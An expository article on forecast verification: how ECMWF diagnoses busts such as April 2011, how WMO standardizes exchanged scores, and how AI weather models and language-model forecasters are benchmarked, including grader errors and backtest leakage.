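On the day being forecast, the composite had high pressure over northern Europe of the kind that blocks the usual westerly winds. Six days earlier, when the forecasts started, the statistically significant features were a trough, or southward dip in the jet stream, over the Rocky Mountains and an area of high pressure over Canada. East of the trough, the air tended to be warm, moist and favorable for thunderstorms, though this signal was not significant at any single grid point.

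The team tested whether thunderstorms played an active part by comparing the trough's actual movement with how fast the winds alone would have carried it east. Heating and friction had almost stopped the trough's leading edge. Rodwell attributes most of this slowing to heat released in large clusters of thunderstorms. If so, a model that gets the storms wrong will also misplace the trough, and the error can travel to Europe along the jet stream.

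### Five questions about a single bust

A composite cannot explain why one particular forecast failed. For that, investigators ask several questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did some ensemble members come close to the outcome? | The weather was uncertain, and the ensemble showed it | The ensemble was too narrow, all its members had the same error, or the outcome was a rare one |
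| Did other centres fail too? | The weather was hard to predict, or every centre lacked the same observations | This centre's analysis or model is suspect |
| Does another centre's analysis repair the forecast? | The starting state was probably at fault | Model error or unpredictability is more likely |
| Does forcing one region towards the truth repair it? | The error began in that region or passed through it | The error came from elsewhere |
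| Were observations missing or rejected there? | This may explain an error in the starting state | The model's short forecast, or the weight given to observations, may explain it |

A bad starting state and a bad model are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Magnusson (2017), in *Diagnostic methods for understanding the origin of forecast errors*, points out that errors in the analysis (the estimated starting state) often come from the model's own short forecast. A model fault can therefore be the original cause even when starting from a different analysis fixes the forecast.

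### The bust of 10 April 2011

*A case study of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, 2012) applies most of these questions to one failure. All five centres compared did badly on forecasts that started around 10 April 2011, and the Met Office recovered first. The scores of ECMWF's ensemble members varied more than usual, and one member did as well as the Met Office's forecast. Rodwell concluded that this failure could not show which centre had the better system.

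Swapping the two centres' starting states was more informative because it showed that, in this case, the starting state mattered more than the choice of model. The Met Office's model reproduced ECMWF's larger errors when it started from ECMWF's analysis, and ECMWF's model reproduced the Met Office's smaller errors when it started from the Met Office's analysis.

The team then used the ensemble to find which part of the starting state mattered most. The two members with the smallest errors over Europe had started with almost the same small changes to the analysis. Two others that had started with the opposite changes ranked worst and sixth worst. The team reran the forecast with the best member's changes confined to smaller and smaller areas. Changes over North America and the eastern Pacific were enough to reduce the errors over western Europe. They strengthened the Rockies trough and the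 ridge of high pressure east of it by 5–10%, which is about the size of a typical error in a weather balloon's measurement, so one balloon could not have reliably detected an error that small in the analysis.

Two large storm clusters were crossing the United States at the time. ECMWF's short forecast had them in roughly the right places, but its rainfall was wrong by more than 25 mm in some areas. Few observations were available to correct the analysis there. Aircraft had apparently avoided the storm west of Lake Michigan, since there were flights in the area on the same weekday a week later. ECMWF's system had rejected satellite readings affected by thick cloud, and the balloon stations were too far apart to capture the storms. The likely cause was a poor starting state around the storms, although the team did not prove that the missing observations had produced the error in the trough.

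Remedies are hard to test on a bust because even a meaningless change can be very likely to improve the forecast. Suppose that tiny, meaningless changes to the starting state produce six-day errors with a mean of 80 m and a standard deviation of 20 m, and that the original forecast missed by 120 m. If the errors are normally distributed, any such change has a 98% chance of improving the forecast, and the average improvement is 40 m. This "chaotic improvement", as Rodwell calls it, is a form of regression to the mean.

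One of the team's own tests may be an example. Removing every observation over land from a single analysis more than halved the error, yet giving observations more weight also helped somewhat. The tests that did not improve the forecast were more informative. One set of balloon readings tended to worsen forecasts a day ahead, but removing it did not reduce the bust. Almost none of the changes to the model's numerical methods reduced it either, so those methods were probably not the main cause.

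ECMWF has since made two changes that address the likely cause. It added American radar measurements of rain to its analysis, and it began to estimate the uncertainty of the short forecast separately for each day's weather. The second change did not fix the April forecast when the team tested it, and the benefit of the radar data was still unknown in 2012.

### Forcing one region towards the truth

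Magnusson used relaxation experiments to trace three later busts. Inside a chosen box, the model's equations get an extra term,

−λ(x − x_ref)

where x is the model's state and x_ref is the analysis for the same moment. With λ = 1/3, the model moves a third of the way towards the analysis at every 20-minute step, so an error inside the box shrinks to about 30% of its size in an hour if nothing renews it. Outside the box the model runs freely. If the forecast for Europe improves, the error must have been inside the box at some point.

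The error need not have started inside the relaxed box, because relaxation also removes errors that are only passing through. Magnusson therefore compared the largest box that hardly improved the forecast with the smallest one that improved it a lot. *Diagnosing remote origins of forecast error* found that relaxation gives results similar to those from remaking the analysis with observations from only certain regions, which takes much more computing.

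| Start of forecast | Ensemble | Where relaxation helped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2014 | Several members had small errors | Subtropical eastern Pacific | Wrong high-level winds in the starting state, in an area with few wind observations |
| 20 October 2015 | No member had an anomaly correlation above 30% | Central Canada | An early error that grew as a cyclone formed near the Great Lakes |
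| 7 March 2016 | Good and bad members differed over the western Atlantic | Western Atlantic | A developing low that the forecast put 4° too far south |

In the 2016 case, relaxing the model as far east as 75°W made little difference, but extending the relaxation to 60°W greatly reduced the error. According to the Bjerknes Centre, a Norwegian climate research centre, the forecast for central Europe was about 5°C too warm, and condensation in the cyclone had amplified a small early error.

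The 2015 case was harder to explain because considerable errors remained even after relaxation over Canada. Model error may have contributed as the cyclone grew. But ECMWF's first good forecast started before the cyclone formed, so the same model could do well from a better starting state.

Some busts may not result from any fault in the forecasting system. Magnusson notes that even a perfect model with a nearly perfect starting state will sometimes fail, because the atmosphere can make tiny errors grow very quickly. In such cases, a reliable ensemble should have a large spread to warn users.

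### What one failure can prove

A single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who states probabilities. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a forecaster is faulty, meaning that events they call 10% likely actually happen 30% of the time. After one such event happens, the chance that the forecaster is faulty rises only to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

Studying only failures also gives misleading lessons, much as scoring only record days creates the forecaster's dilemma. A feature that precedes most bad forecasts may precede most good ones too. Hauser, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *‘Forecast busts’ over Europe in ERA5 reforecasts*, therefore compared the worst 5% of six-day forecasts between 1979 and 2023 with the best 5%. The large-scale weather pattern over the Atlantic and Europe changed during roughly 60% of the forecasts in each group, so a change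 alone does not explain the failures. The changes came later in the bad forecasts than in the good ones.

Studying only the busts might also have led someone to advise users to distrust every forecast that involved a block. Rodwell's composite linked busts to high pressure over northern Europe, but *Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) found that such blocks dominate the good forecasts. In many of these, a block was already present at the start.

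Rodwell's team tested its precursor on later dates, from November 2010 to March 2012. The team selected 84 start times when the Rockies trough and the unstable air were both present, regardless of how the forecasts turned out. Errors over western Europe were about 30% larger than at other times. This is better evidence than the composite because the sample includes successful forecasts. However, many of the 84 forecasts started only 12 hours apart, so they represent far fewer independent weather situations. The sample also includes the April 2011 bust that prompted the investigation. Hauser and colleagues later found the same trough before busts in the ERA5 reforecasts. Their sample covers all the years of the original composite, so this mainly shows that the result does not depend on one model version.

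The precursor is also a weak predictor of any single forecast's quality. Hauser and colleagues trained a neural network to sort forecasts into five classes of quality using only the starting maps. In early results, it chose the right class 29% of the time and was within one class 65% of the time. If the classes are equally common, random guessing would choose the right class 20% of the time, and always choosing the middle class would be within one class 60% of the time.

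### Event reviews

ECMWF also keeps a public record of individual cases, including ones it forecast well. Magnusson's *ECMWF Severe Event Catalogue* describes a collection that began in 2013 and now has more than 150 cases, each with its own page. Staff use it to choose cases for testing new model versions and to start further research. One entry covers the storm of 16 April 2024, when 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai airport. A week ahead, the ensemble mean for the area was already 70–80 mm, while all 1,800 reforecasts for that time of year had less than 25 mm. Even on the last day, ensemble members ranged from 20 to almost 200 mm.

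The catalogue has no fixed rule for including an event. Staff consider its severity, news coverage, requests from users, the available observations and how much time they have. They usually define the event afterwards by choosing the worst-affected area, and they have included few false alarms. The catalogue is therefore useful for finding faults but cannot show how often ECMWF forecasts severe weather correctly.

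ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) avoids part of this bias by examining every week of the summer, the warmest on record in western Europe. France had four heatwaves, in the weeks starting 25 May, 22 June, 6 July and 10 August. Forecasts for the second week ahead got the timing of the first three right but missed the one in August. They also missed a cold spell in early May and the cooler break between the May and June heatwaves, which a review of heatwaves alone might have left out.

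At longer lead times, the forecasts correctly favoured a warm, dry summer in western and central Europe but gave little guidance about which weeks would be hottest. The forecasts became warmer as the season went on, possibly because the soil was drying out, but ECMWF says it needs further experiments to confirm this. The week-by-week comparison uses ensemble means, so it does not show how much probability the ensemble gave to the August heatwave.

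### Known faults and AI models

ECMWF publishes lists of known faults for its physics-based and AI models, with their causes where it has found them. The lists help users only if they are up to date. On 14 May 2025 ECMWF made an emergency fix to soil moisture in its physics-based forecasts, and in July it apologised for not telling users sooner (ECMWF, 2025).

Soil moisture also caused forecast errors in the AI model. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes false rain that repeatedly appeared at the same grid points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The excess was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF found that the model had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain because training gave soil moisture too much weight. It cut that weight by a factor of 100 and trained a new version, which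 removed the false rain and went live on 31 July 2025.

Physics-based models allow a more direct repair. ECMWF's *How to pinpoint the sources of forecast errors* describes how researchers traced errors in the structure of tropical cyclones to unrealistic temperatures, and then to the way the model calculated the path of air through very strong winds. Repeating the calculation more times solved the problem. Investigators can also separate the effects of wind, storms and radiation on a forecast temperature, as Rodwell's team did for April 2011. An AI model has no separate part for any of these. Its developers can change the training data, the loss function or the design, but retraining may alter forecasts everywhere. The new version of AIFS had equivalent but not identical skill and bias, so even a narrow repair requires full verification.

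AI forecasts make other parts of the investigation easier. ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles start from the same states, including the small changes that distinguish the members, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the model from that of the starting state. If only one fails, its model is suspect. If both fail, the cause could be the analysis or unpredictable weather. AI forecasts also take so little computing that investigators could repeat every test on hundreds of good forecasts, which would help them recognise when a forecast improved only because of chaos.

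Relaxation also works on AI models. In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) built a small AI model and replaced its forecast in selected regions with ERA5 data after every 12-hour step. Correcting the stratosphere or the lowest part of the atmosphere greatly improved medium-range forecasts for the mid-latitudes, while correcting the tropics made almost no difference.

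They also calculated the gradient of the forecast error, which measures how much a slight change to each number in the starting state would change the error. Standard AI software computes this gradient automatically. The areas of high sensitivity overlapped with those where relaxation helped most, and the tropics again had little influence.

Perkan and colleagues conclude that weather models in general need a better stratosphere and lower atmosphere, but their experiment supports this only weakly. Their model has a grid spacing of three degrees, about 330 km, and covers only the lower part of the stratosphere, so some of the benefit may come from repairing the model's weakest parts. A gradient also shows where changing the starting state would reduce the forecast error, which is not necessarily where the analysis was wrong, because a change can improve the forecast by cancelling a fault in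 the model.

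## Exchanging scores between countries under common rules

ECMWF learned about the April 2011 bust by swapping starting states with the Met Office. Most comparisons between countries are less thorough and rely on the scores that each centre publishes. Two centres' scores are comparable only if both used the same grid, region, climatology, truth and formula. Each of these can change a score without any change in the forecast:

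- Grid: coarse cells average away small features, along with the errors in them. If small features account for 20% of the squared error, a centre whose grid is too coarse to show them reports a root mean square error about 11% lower.
- Region: errors in 500 hPa height are smaller in the tropics. If the typical error is 50 m north of 20°N and 15 m between there and the equator, a centre that counts the whole northern hemisphere reports about 41 m.
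- Climatology: suppose temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 3°C, and a forecast has an anomaly correlation of 0.60. A climatology that is 1°C too cold raises this to 0.64, because the forecast and the outcome then both look warmer than normal.
- Formula: if the error is 40 m on half of all days and 60 m on the rest, the plain average is 50 m but the root of the average squared error is 51 m. That 2% gap is about four times the effect of a typical single change to a good model.

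The choice of truth matters because forecasts tend to score better against their own centre's analysis.

### The WMO manual and the lead centres

WMO (2023) sets common rules in its manual WMO-No. 485, part of its technical regulations. The manual separates mandatory practices from recommended ones. Centres that exchange global forecast scores must calculate a fixed set of them every day and submit them every month. They must also report changes to their models, so that readers can connect a jump in the scores with an upgrade.

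WMO's *Forecast Verifications* lists three lead centres that collect the results. ECMWF collects them for single ("deterministic") forecasts, the Japan Meteorological Agency for ensembles, and the third centre for long-range forecasts, which cover periods from a month to two years ahead.

For ensembles, centres must send the error of the ensemble mean, the spread and the CRPS. WMO also recommends sending reliability tables, from which the lead centre can calculate several other probability scores.

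In its 2007 rules for long-range forecasts, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, WMO asked for ROC curves, reliability diagrams and skill relative to climatology. It called error bars essential because long-range forecasts provide so few cases, but it let centres add them last, by the end of the second year. Early readers could therefore have seen scores without knowing how uncertain those scores were.

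### From one forecast to the shared website

Suppose Canada's weather service starts a forecast at midnight universal time on 10 March and wants to score its 500 hPa height for 15 March. Under the rules for single forecasts, the score reaches the website as follows:

1. The service puts the forecast and its own analysis for 15 March on a grid with a spacing of 1.5° of latitude and longitude, about 167 km from north to south. It averages the model's smaller cells by area. With a 15 km model grid, about 120 of them fit into one large cell near the equator.
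2. It subtracts the analysis from the forecast at every point north of 20°N and calculates the mean error and the root mean square error. For the anomaly correlation, it uses a climatology that ECMWF supplies for each day of the year.
3. It also compares the forecast with weather balloon readings, using the nearest point on the model's original grid. A lead centre updates the list of balloon stations every year.
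4. It repeats the work for eight other regions, for lead times of one to ten days, and for forecasts that start at noon.
5. After the end of March, it sends the month's scores to ECMWF.
6. ECMWF averages the squared errors before taking the root, and plots the result beside those of other centres. If it has daily scores, it also estimates their uncertainty with a block bootstrap, using blocks of three days.

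According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, the website is meant to give forecasters consistent information about the models they use and to help centres improve those models. A forecaster in a country without a global model can use the website to decide which foreign model to trust.

### The 2011 revision

Centres exchanged scores long before 2011 but did not all apply the rules in the same way. *The importance of standardised verification procedures for inter-comparison of global NWP model* (Richardson and Mittermaier, 2011) describes four changes meant to make the results more consistent and more relevant to modern models.

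The spacing of the verification grid went from 2.5° to 1.5°. A grid can only represent waves at least two cells long, so the shortest wave that counts in the scores went from about 560 km to about 330 km. Many models could already represent much smaller features. WMO describes 1.5° as a compromise between the models' different grids, the available climatologies, the computing required and the wish to compare new forecasts with older, coarser ones.

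The second change specified how centres move forecasts to this grid. They must keep features that the grid can show and add no further smoothing, because smoothing is an easy way to lower the squared error. The third change required all centres to use the same climatology, which ECMWF made from ERA-Interim.

The fourth change added measures of forecast activity, meaning how strongly a forecast varies compared with the analysis. A forecast with half the real variation can have a smaller squared error than a realistic one, but its activity would be 0.5 instead of 1, which shows that it is too smooth. The manual recommends these measures but does not require centres to report them.

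A WMO commission endorsed the changes in November 2010, and the organization's congress approved them in 2011. WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2011) sets out how they would start. ECMWF and the Canadian, Japanese and British centres would go first, and others would join when ready. The old and new exchanges would run side by side from June until at least December 2011, which would help show whether a jump in a centre's scores came from the new rules or from better forecasts. Japan also agreed to report how much the new climatology changed its scores.

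### Scores for individual weather stations

At the start of 2011 the exchange still left out rain, wind and temperature near the ground, which matter most to the public. A WMO expert team agreed on rules for these in October 2014, according to ECMWF. Centres now score forecasts separately for each weather station, using the nearest model grid point.

Centres correct forecast temperatures for any difference in height between the station and the model's ground, at 6.5°C per kilometre. ECMWF's sample record is for a station near Prague at 302 m, where the model's ground is at 248 m, so a centre would lower the forecast temperature there by 0.35°C. The record itself covers rain in October 2014 and shows a mean error of 0.95 mm a day for one-day forecasts and 1.15 mm for two-day forecasts.

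For strong wind and heavy rain, centres send the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct forecasts of no event. Users can add these counts for any region they choose, which they could not do with percentages. Suppose a model forecast one of two days with heavy rain at one station and nine of ten at another. Averaging the hit rates of 50% and 90% gives 70%, but the model forecast 10 of the 12 days, or 83%.

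Centres may use different lists of stations, because a user comparing two models can use only the stations on both lists. WMO advises grouping places with similar climates, because 10 mm of rain is routine in some places and rare in others. It also recommends sending scores against weather balloon observations separately for each station, and plans to phase out the exchange of regional averages.

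### Weak points of the exchange

Centres calculate their own scores. According to ECMWF, when a station file arrives, a program checks its syntax, archives it and adds the contents to a database. The syntax check can't find a mistake in the interpolation. Bröcker and colleagues suggest an official set of standard code and plots, which would make such mistakes less likely.

Checking a score independently requires the forecasts themselves. By January 2011, ECMWF had begun collecting global rain forecasts from several other centres and scoring the Japanese and British ones itself, using a new measure designed to track long-term progress.

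Even centres that make no mistakes score their forecasts against different data. WMO recommends that each centre discard balloon readings that its own analysis system rejected, and some systems are stricter than others. If the differences between readings and the short forecast are normally distributed, discarding those beyond 3 standard deviations lowers their mean square by about 3%, and discarding those beyond 2.5 lowers it by about 9%. The effect on scores for longer forecasts should be smaller, because their errors are less correlated with those of the short forecast.

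In 2011 WMO's verification group saw "no simple solution" that would exclude bad readings and still give every centre the same observations. WMO (2012) then encouraged centres to exchange their observation lists and daily scores for at least one summer and one winter month, so they could measure the effect.

Participation has also been uneven. In 2010 WMO's commission asked all centres that produce ensembles to send scores to the lead centre, which suggests that some had not been doing so. The exchanged scores have further gaps because some measures are optional.

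Developers may also tune their models to widely watched scores. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, expect this risk to grow for both AI and physics-based models as evaluation has more influence on development. A model may then do well on everything its developers test and be trusted too much on things they don't test. The exchange has made scores easier to compare, but it is hard to tell how much it has improved forecasts, since observations, computers and models were all improving anyway.

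### AI and the next revision

AI lets developers tune more directly, by training a model on the score itself. Verification experts discussed this at a workshop in Montreal and online on 22 and 23 October 2025. More than 200 people took part, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). The experts noted that some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth and others to forecasts with too much rain. They wanted practical tools for detecting physically unrealistic forecasts, and planned more testing in Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions.

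Environment and Climate Change Canada, the workshop's organiser, says in *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers* that the workshop would inform a revision of WMO's verification rules. That revision had begun in 2023, and the stated reason for it was a change in WMO's forecast-sharing requirements rather than AI. WMO's *Task Team on Reviewing NWP Standardized Verification* explains that centres were being required to share forecasts of more quantities on finer grids, so the rules for scoring those forecasts had to be updated.

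In July 2026 a WMO committee met in Bonn to prepare amendments to the manual ahead of a commission session on 23–27 November. Its published agenda also included technical guidance on AI.

### Comparing AI, hybrid and physics-based models

The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which WMO supports, collects forecasts instead of scores. By July 2026 it had 42 sets of forecasts from 11 institutions, according to McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*. Its design differs from the routine exchange in several ways:

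| | Routine exchange of single-forecast scores | WP-MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Centres send | Scores | Forecasts |
| Grid | 1.5° for comparisons with analyses | 0.25° |
| Truth | Own analysis, balloons and stations | Analyses from five centres, with equal weight in the first results |
| Starting state | The centre's own | The centre's own in one set, ECMWF's in another |
| Dates | Every day | Every third day of 2024, 122 in all |

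The project chose 2024 for the test to keep it separate from the training data. Many AI models were trained on weather data up to 2022, and developers often adjusted them using data from a few later years. The three-day gap between cases makes them more independent. Contributors cannot change forecasts already in the archive, but they can add new ones, so a developer could still submit an improved version after seeing the first results.

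Starting all models from ECMWF's analysis helps separate the quality of a model from that of its starting state. Every physics-based model had smaller errors when started this way. For temperature at 500 hPa, Germany's model became indistinguishable from ECMWF's, so its usually larger errors on this measure seem to come mainly from its starting states.

The result is harder to interpret for AI models. The Canadian and American ones also improved between days three and seven when started from ECMWF's analysis. They may have benefited from a more accurate start, but they had also trained on ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses, so they may work best with data of that kind. Germany's AI model trained on German data instead. If it also improves when started from ECMWF's analysis, the more accurate start becomes the more likely explanation.

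The first results also show why root mean square error is not enough. The Chinese AI model had the smallest temperature errors after day seven, but its ten-day winds lacked energy in features as large as 8,000 km across. Its developers had trained it to minimise squared error up to ten days ahead, and its forecasts resemble the average of an ensemble. All the AI models lacked energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km. Measures of forecast activity could reveal smoothing as severe as the Chinese model's, but they are still optional in the routine exchange.

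Hybrid models keep more detail than AI forecasts. They run a physics-based model and continually pull its largest features towards an AI forecast. The Canadian and British hybrids had temperature errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, but about 0.1 to 0.2°C larger than those of their guiding AI forecasts. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute this gap to the hybrids' extra detail, which exposes them to the double penalty. A centre that chose by squared error alone would choose the AI forecast over the hybrid, even though the hybrid's forecasts look more like real weather.

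WP-MIP covers one year and has no ensembles, so it provides little evidence about how well models forecast rare events or probabilities. Its test year is also becoming less useful as AI models train on more recent data. ECMWF's current AI ensemble trained on analyses up to 2024, so it could not be tested fairly on WP-MIP's year. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect that future comparisons may need a different design, but have not yet settled on one.

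### Live leaderboards

Live forecasts, such as those in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, avoid overlap with training data. Private organisations now run live rankings too. In *Operational WeatherBench*, Brightband scores AI and physics-based models daily with standard measures, and it publishes the tools so outsiders can repeat the calculations. This openness is more important because Brightband also develops AI weather forecasts.

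Private leaderboards do not have to follow WMO's manual. Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* publishes scores for many models along with its evaluation code, but it uses its own climatology, calculated from ERA5 data for 1990 to 2019 without correcting for warming during those years. Recent forecasts and outcomes will both tend to be warmer than that baseline, which can raise the anomaly correlation for temperature, as the climatology that was 1°C too cold did in the earlier example. The same model could therefore have different anomaly correlations on Google's site and WMO's.

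## Applying these methods to AI forecasters and learned world models

An auditor can test an AI forecaster much as a weather centre tests a model, by collecting its probabilities in advance and scoring them against what happened. Since 2024 several groups have done this with language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. Auditors can use the scores from meteorology almost unchanged, but getting uncontaminated forecasts and correct outcomes is much harder than it is for weather.

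### Live scoring

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots. Its *FutureEval* describes a $50,000 contest that repeats every four months, in which hand-picked professionals forecast some of the same questions. In spring 2026 the bots were scored on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It also chose a team of ten bots using only the other questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99.

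For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. This is the difference between two logarithmic scores. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed the professionals by an average of 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. In spring, the 95% interval for the bots' average score against the professionals ran from −4.9 to 2.4, which implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. Metaculus would need roughly 800 shared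 questions for a gap of 1.25 points to reach significance. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and releases new questions for it every two weeks. Some come from templates applied to data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Others come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. The research group Epoch AI points out that AI models cannot have trained on the answers, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

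Karger et al. originally found in *ForecastBench* that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on 200 questions. By summer 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

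However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. ForecastBench bridges the gap with a difficulty adjustment, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives as

adjusted score = Brier score − question's estimated difficulty + average difficulty

Suppose superforecasters scored 0.09 on old questions with an average difficulty of 0.15, and an AI scores 0.10 on new ones with an estimated difficulty of 0.17. Adjusting for the difference in difficulty lowers the AI's score to 0.08, so it beats the superforecasters. If the new questions were actually no harder, the AI should have lost. ECMWF avoids this problem by running the fixed model behind ERA5 on the same days as its current model. The Forecasting Research Institute can't extend people's 2024 forecasts to new questions, but it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn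 2026.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know where the template questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services.

### Reliability and skill

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) measured reliability as well as accuracy. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026. The models could search for information published before that date. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.17, which is 31% better than always forecasting 50%.

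GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error of 0.058, compared with 0.110 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although their Brier scores were similar. Even a perfectly reliable forecaster would have an average expected calibration error of about 0.06 by chance if its 287 forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore consistent with perfect reliability, while Claude's error is probably too large to be due to chance.

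Always forecasting 50% is a weak baseline when most questions end in "no". In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) instead used the overall frequency of "yes" as the baseline, the equivalent of climatology in weather forecasting. They gave six older models the same 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. On the later half of the questions, settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, against about 0.216 for the baseline, a skill of 11–15%. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model had a skill of −8%.

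An auditor who ranks forecasters only by expected calibration error can also choose the less informative one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance has no calibration error. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster has a calibration error of about 0.01 but a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

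### Who decides what happened

A temperature forecast can be checked against a thermometer reading, but someone has to decide whether a ceasefire "held" or a company "launched" a product. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that deciding this is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting. A model that forecasts well may therefore still judge outcomes poorly.

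*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, settled 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, compared with 98.2% for the human answers submitted to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's markets. In a study by the blockchain company Chainlink Labs, 99.7% of the answers to sports questions were correct. Language models did worse on questions that depended on the order of two events, or that required transcribing a video and counting how often a speaker used a phrase.

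Newer models make fewer mistakes when settling questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to settle 1,499 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 decided when the copies disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the answers. Two were the opposite of the correct answer, and in two other cases the question should have been cancelled because the required data were unavailable. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

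The Gemini agents would not have cancelled any questions by themselves. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. Adding more copies does little to correct a habit they share. The two copies with the same prompt disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the differently prompted one about 100 times.

Even a few grading errors matter when events are rare. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, the forecaster says 2%, and the grader records the wrong outcome in a random 2% of cases. The grader will then record the event as happening 3.9% of the time, and the expected Brier score will nearly double, from 0.020 to 0.038. The forecaster would also get a better expected score by stating 3.9%, so the score no longer rewards honest forecasts.

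A different problem arises when a grader shares a forecaster's errors, as can happen when a weather centre scores a forecast against its own analysis. In Bosse's study, Gemini 3 Pro helped settle the questions and also had the best Brier score, 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Suppose 2% of the settled answers were wrong, and Gemini had given those wrong answers an 80% chance while GPT-5 had given them 20%. Those errors alone would have given Gemini a lead of 0.012, most of the 0.015 gap. These assumptions are extreme, and Gemini may well have been the better forecaster, but a grader from another developer would have made the comparison fairer.

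Scoring against a crowd's forecast raises the same difficulty. According to a 2025 presentation of ForecastBench, the benchmark's leaderboard scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast. A bot that copies the market price will score well at first, whether or not the crowd is right.

### Why backtests leak

Waiting for events takes months, so developers often backtest a model by asking it about past events as if it were still, say, March 2024. Weather centres make reforecasts for the same reason. But language models are trained on much of the internet, and if a model's training data extend beyond March 2024, they may include the outcome.

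Developers usually respond by choosing events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly end. Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are unreliable. GPT-4o normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, a month later than the official one, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. It is safest to use only events after the model's release date.

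Li and colleagues treated every question settled after 30 June 2025 as new to all four Claude models, but three of the models have later training cutoffs, one as late as January 2026. Going by the stated dates, only Claude Opus 4.1 was tested entirely on questions settled after its cutoff. It had the best score of the four, so the others gained no obvious advantage from training on later text.

A question can also give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2025 backtests a model on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" Backtests use questions whose answers are already known, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that has the year of the test can therefore infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way. In a third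 set, which its developers had generated from news reports, simple classifiers got more than 80% right by using patterns in the questions.

Search engines are another source of leakage. They often show an old date on a page that has since been updated, and they rank old pages using today's knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special link with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

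FABench has stronger protection against leaks of later information. It combines an archive of 20.1 million news pages, all captured before the forecast date, with a live web search in which a language model removes pages containing later information. This filter withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. Wang and colleagues repeated 3,087 of its decisions with more reasoning effort and found that it had wrongly passed 0.5% of the pages. The second check used the same kind of model, so it probably missed some of the same leaks. The archive provides better evidence because it excludes later pages by design and still gave about four fifths of the full search's improvement.

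Developers released most of FABench's models after 1 July 2026, so the training data could have included some outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that it didn't, because the best model's Brier score without search was no better than about 0.20. But a model that had memorized 19% of the outcomes and assigned a probability of 50% on all other questions would get the same score, so the result rules out widespread leakage but not a moderate amount.

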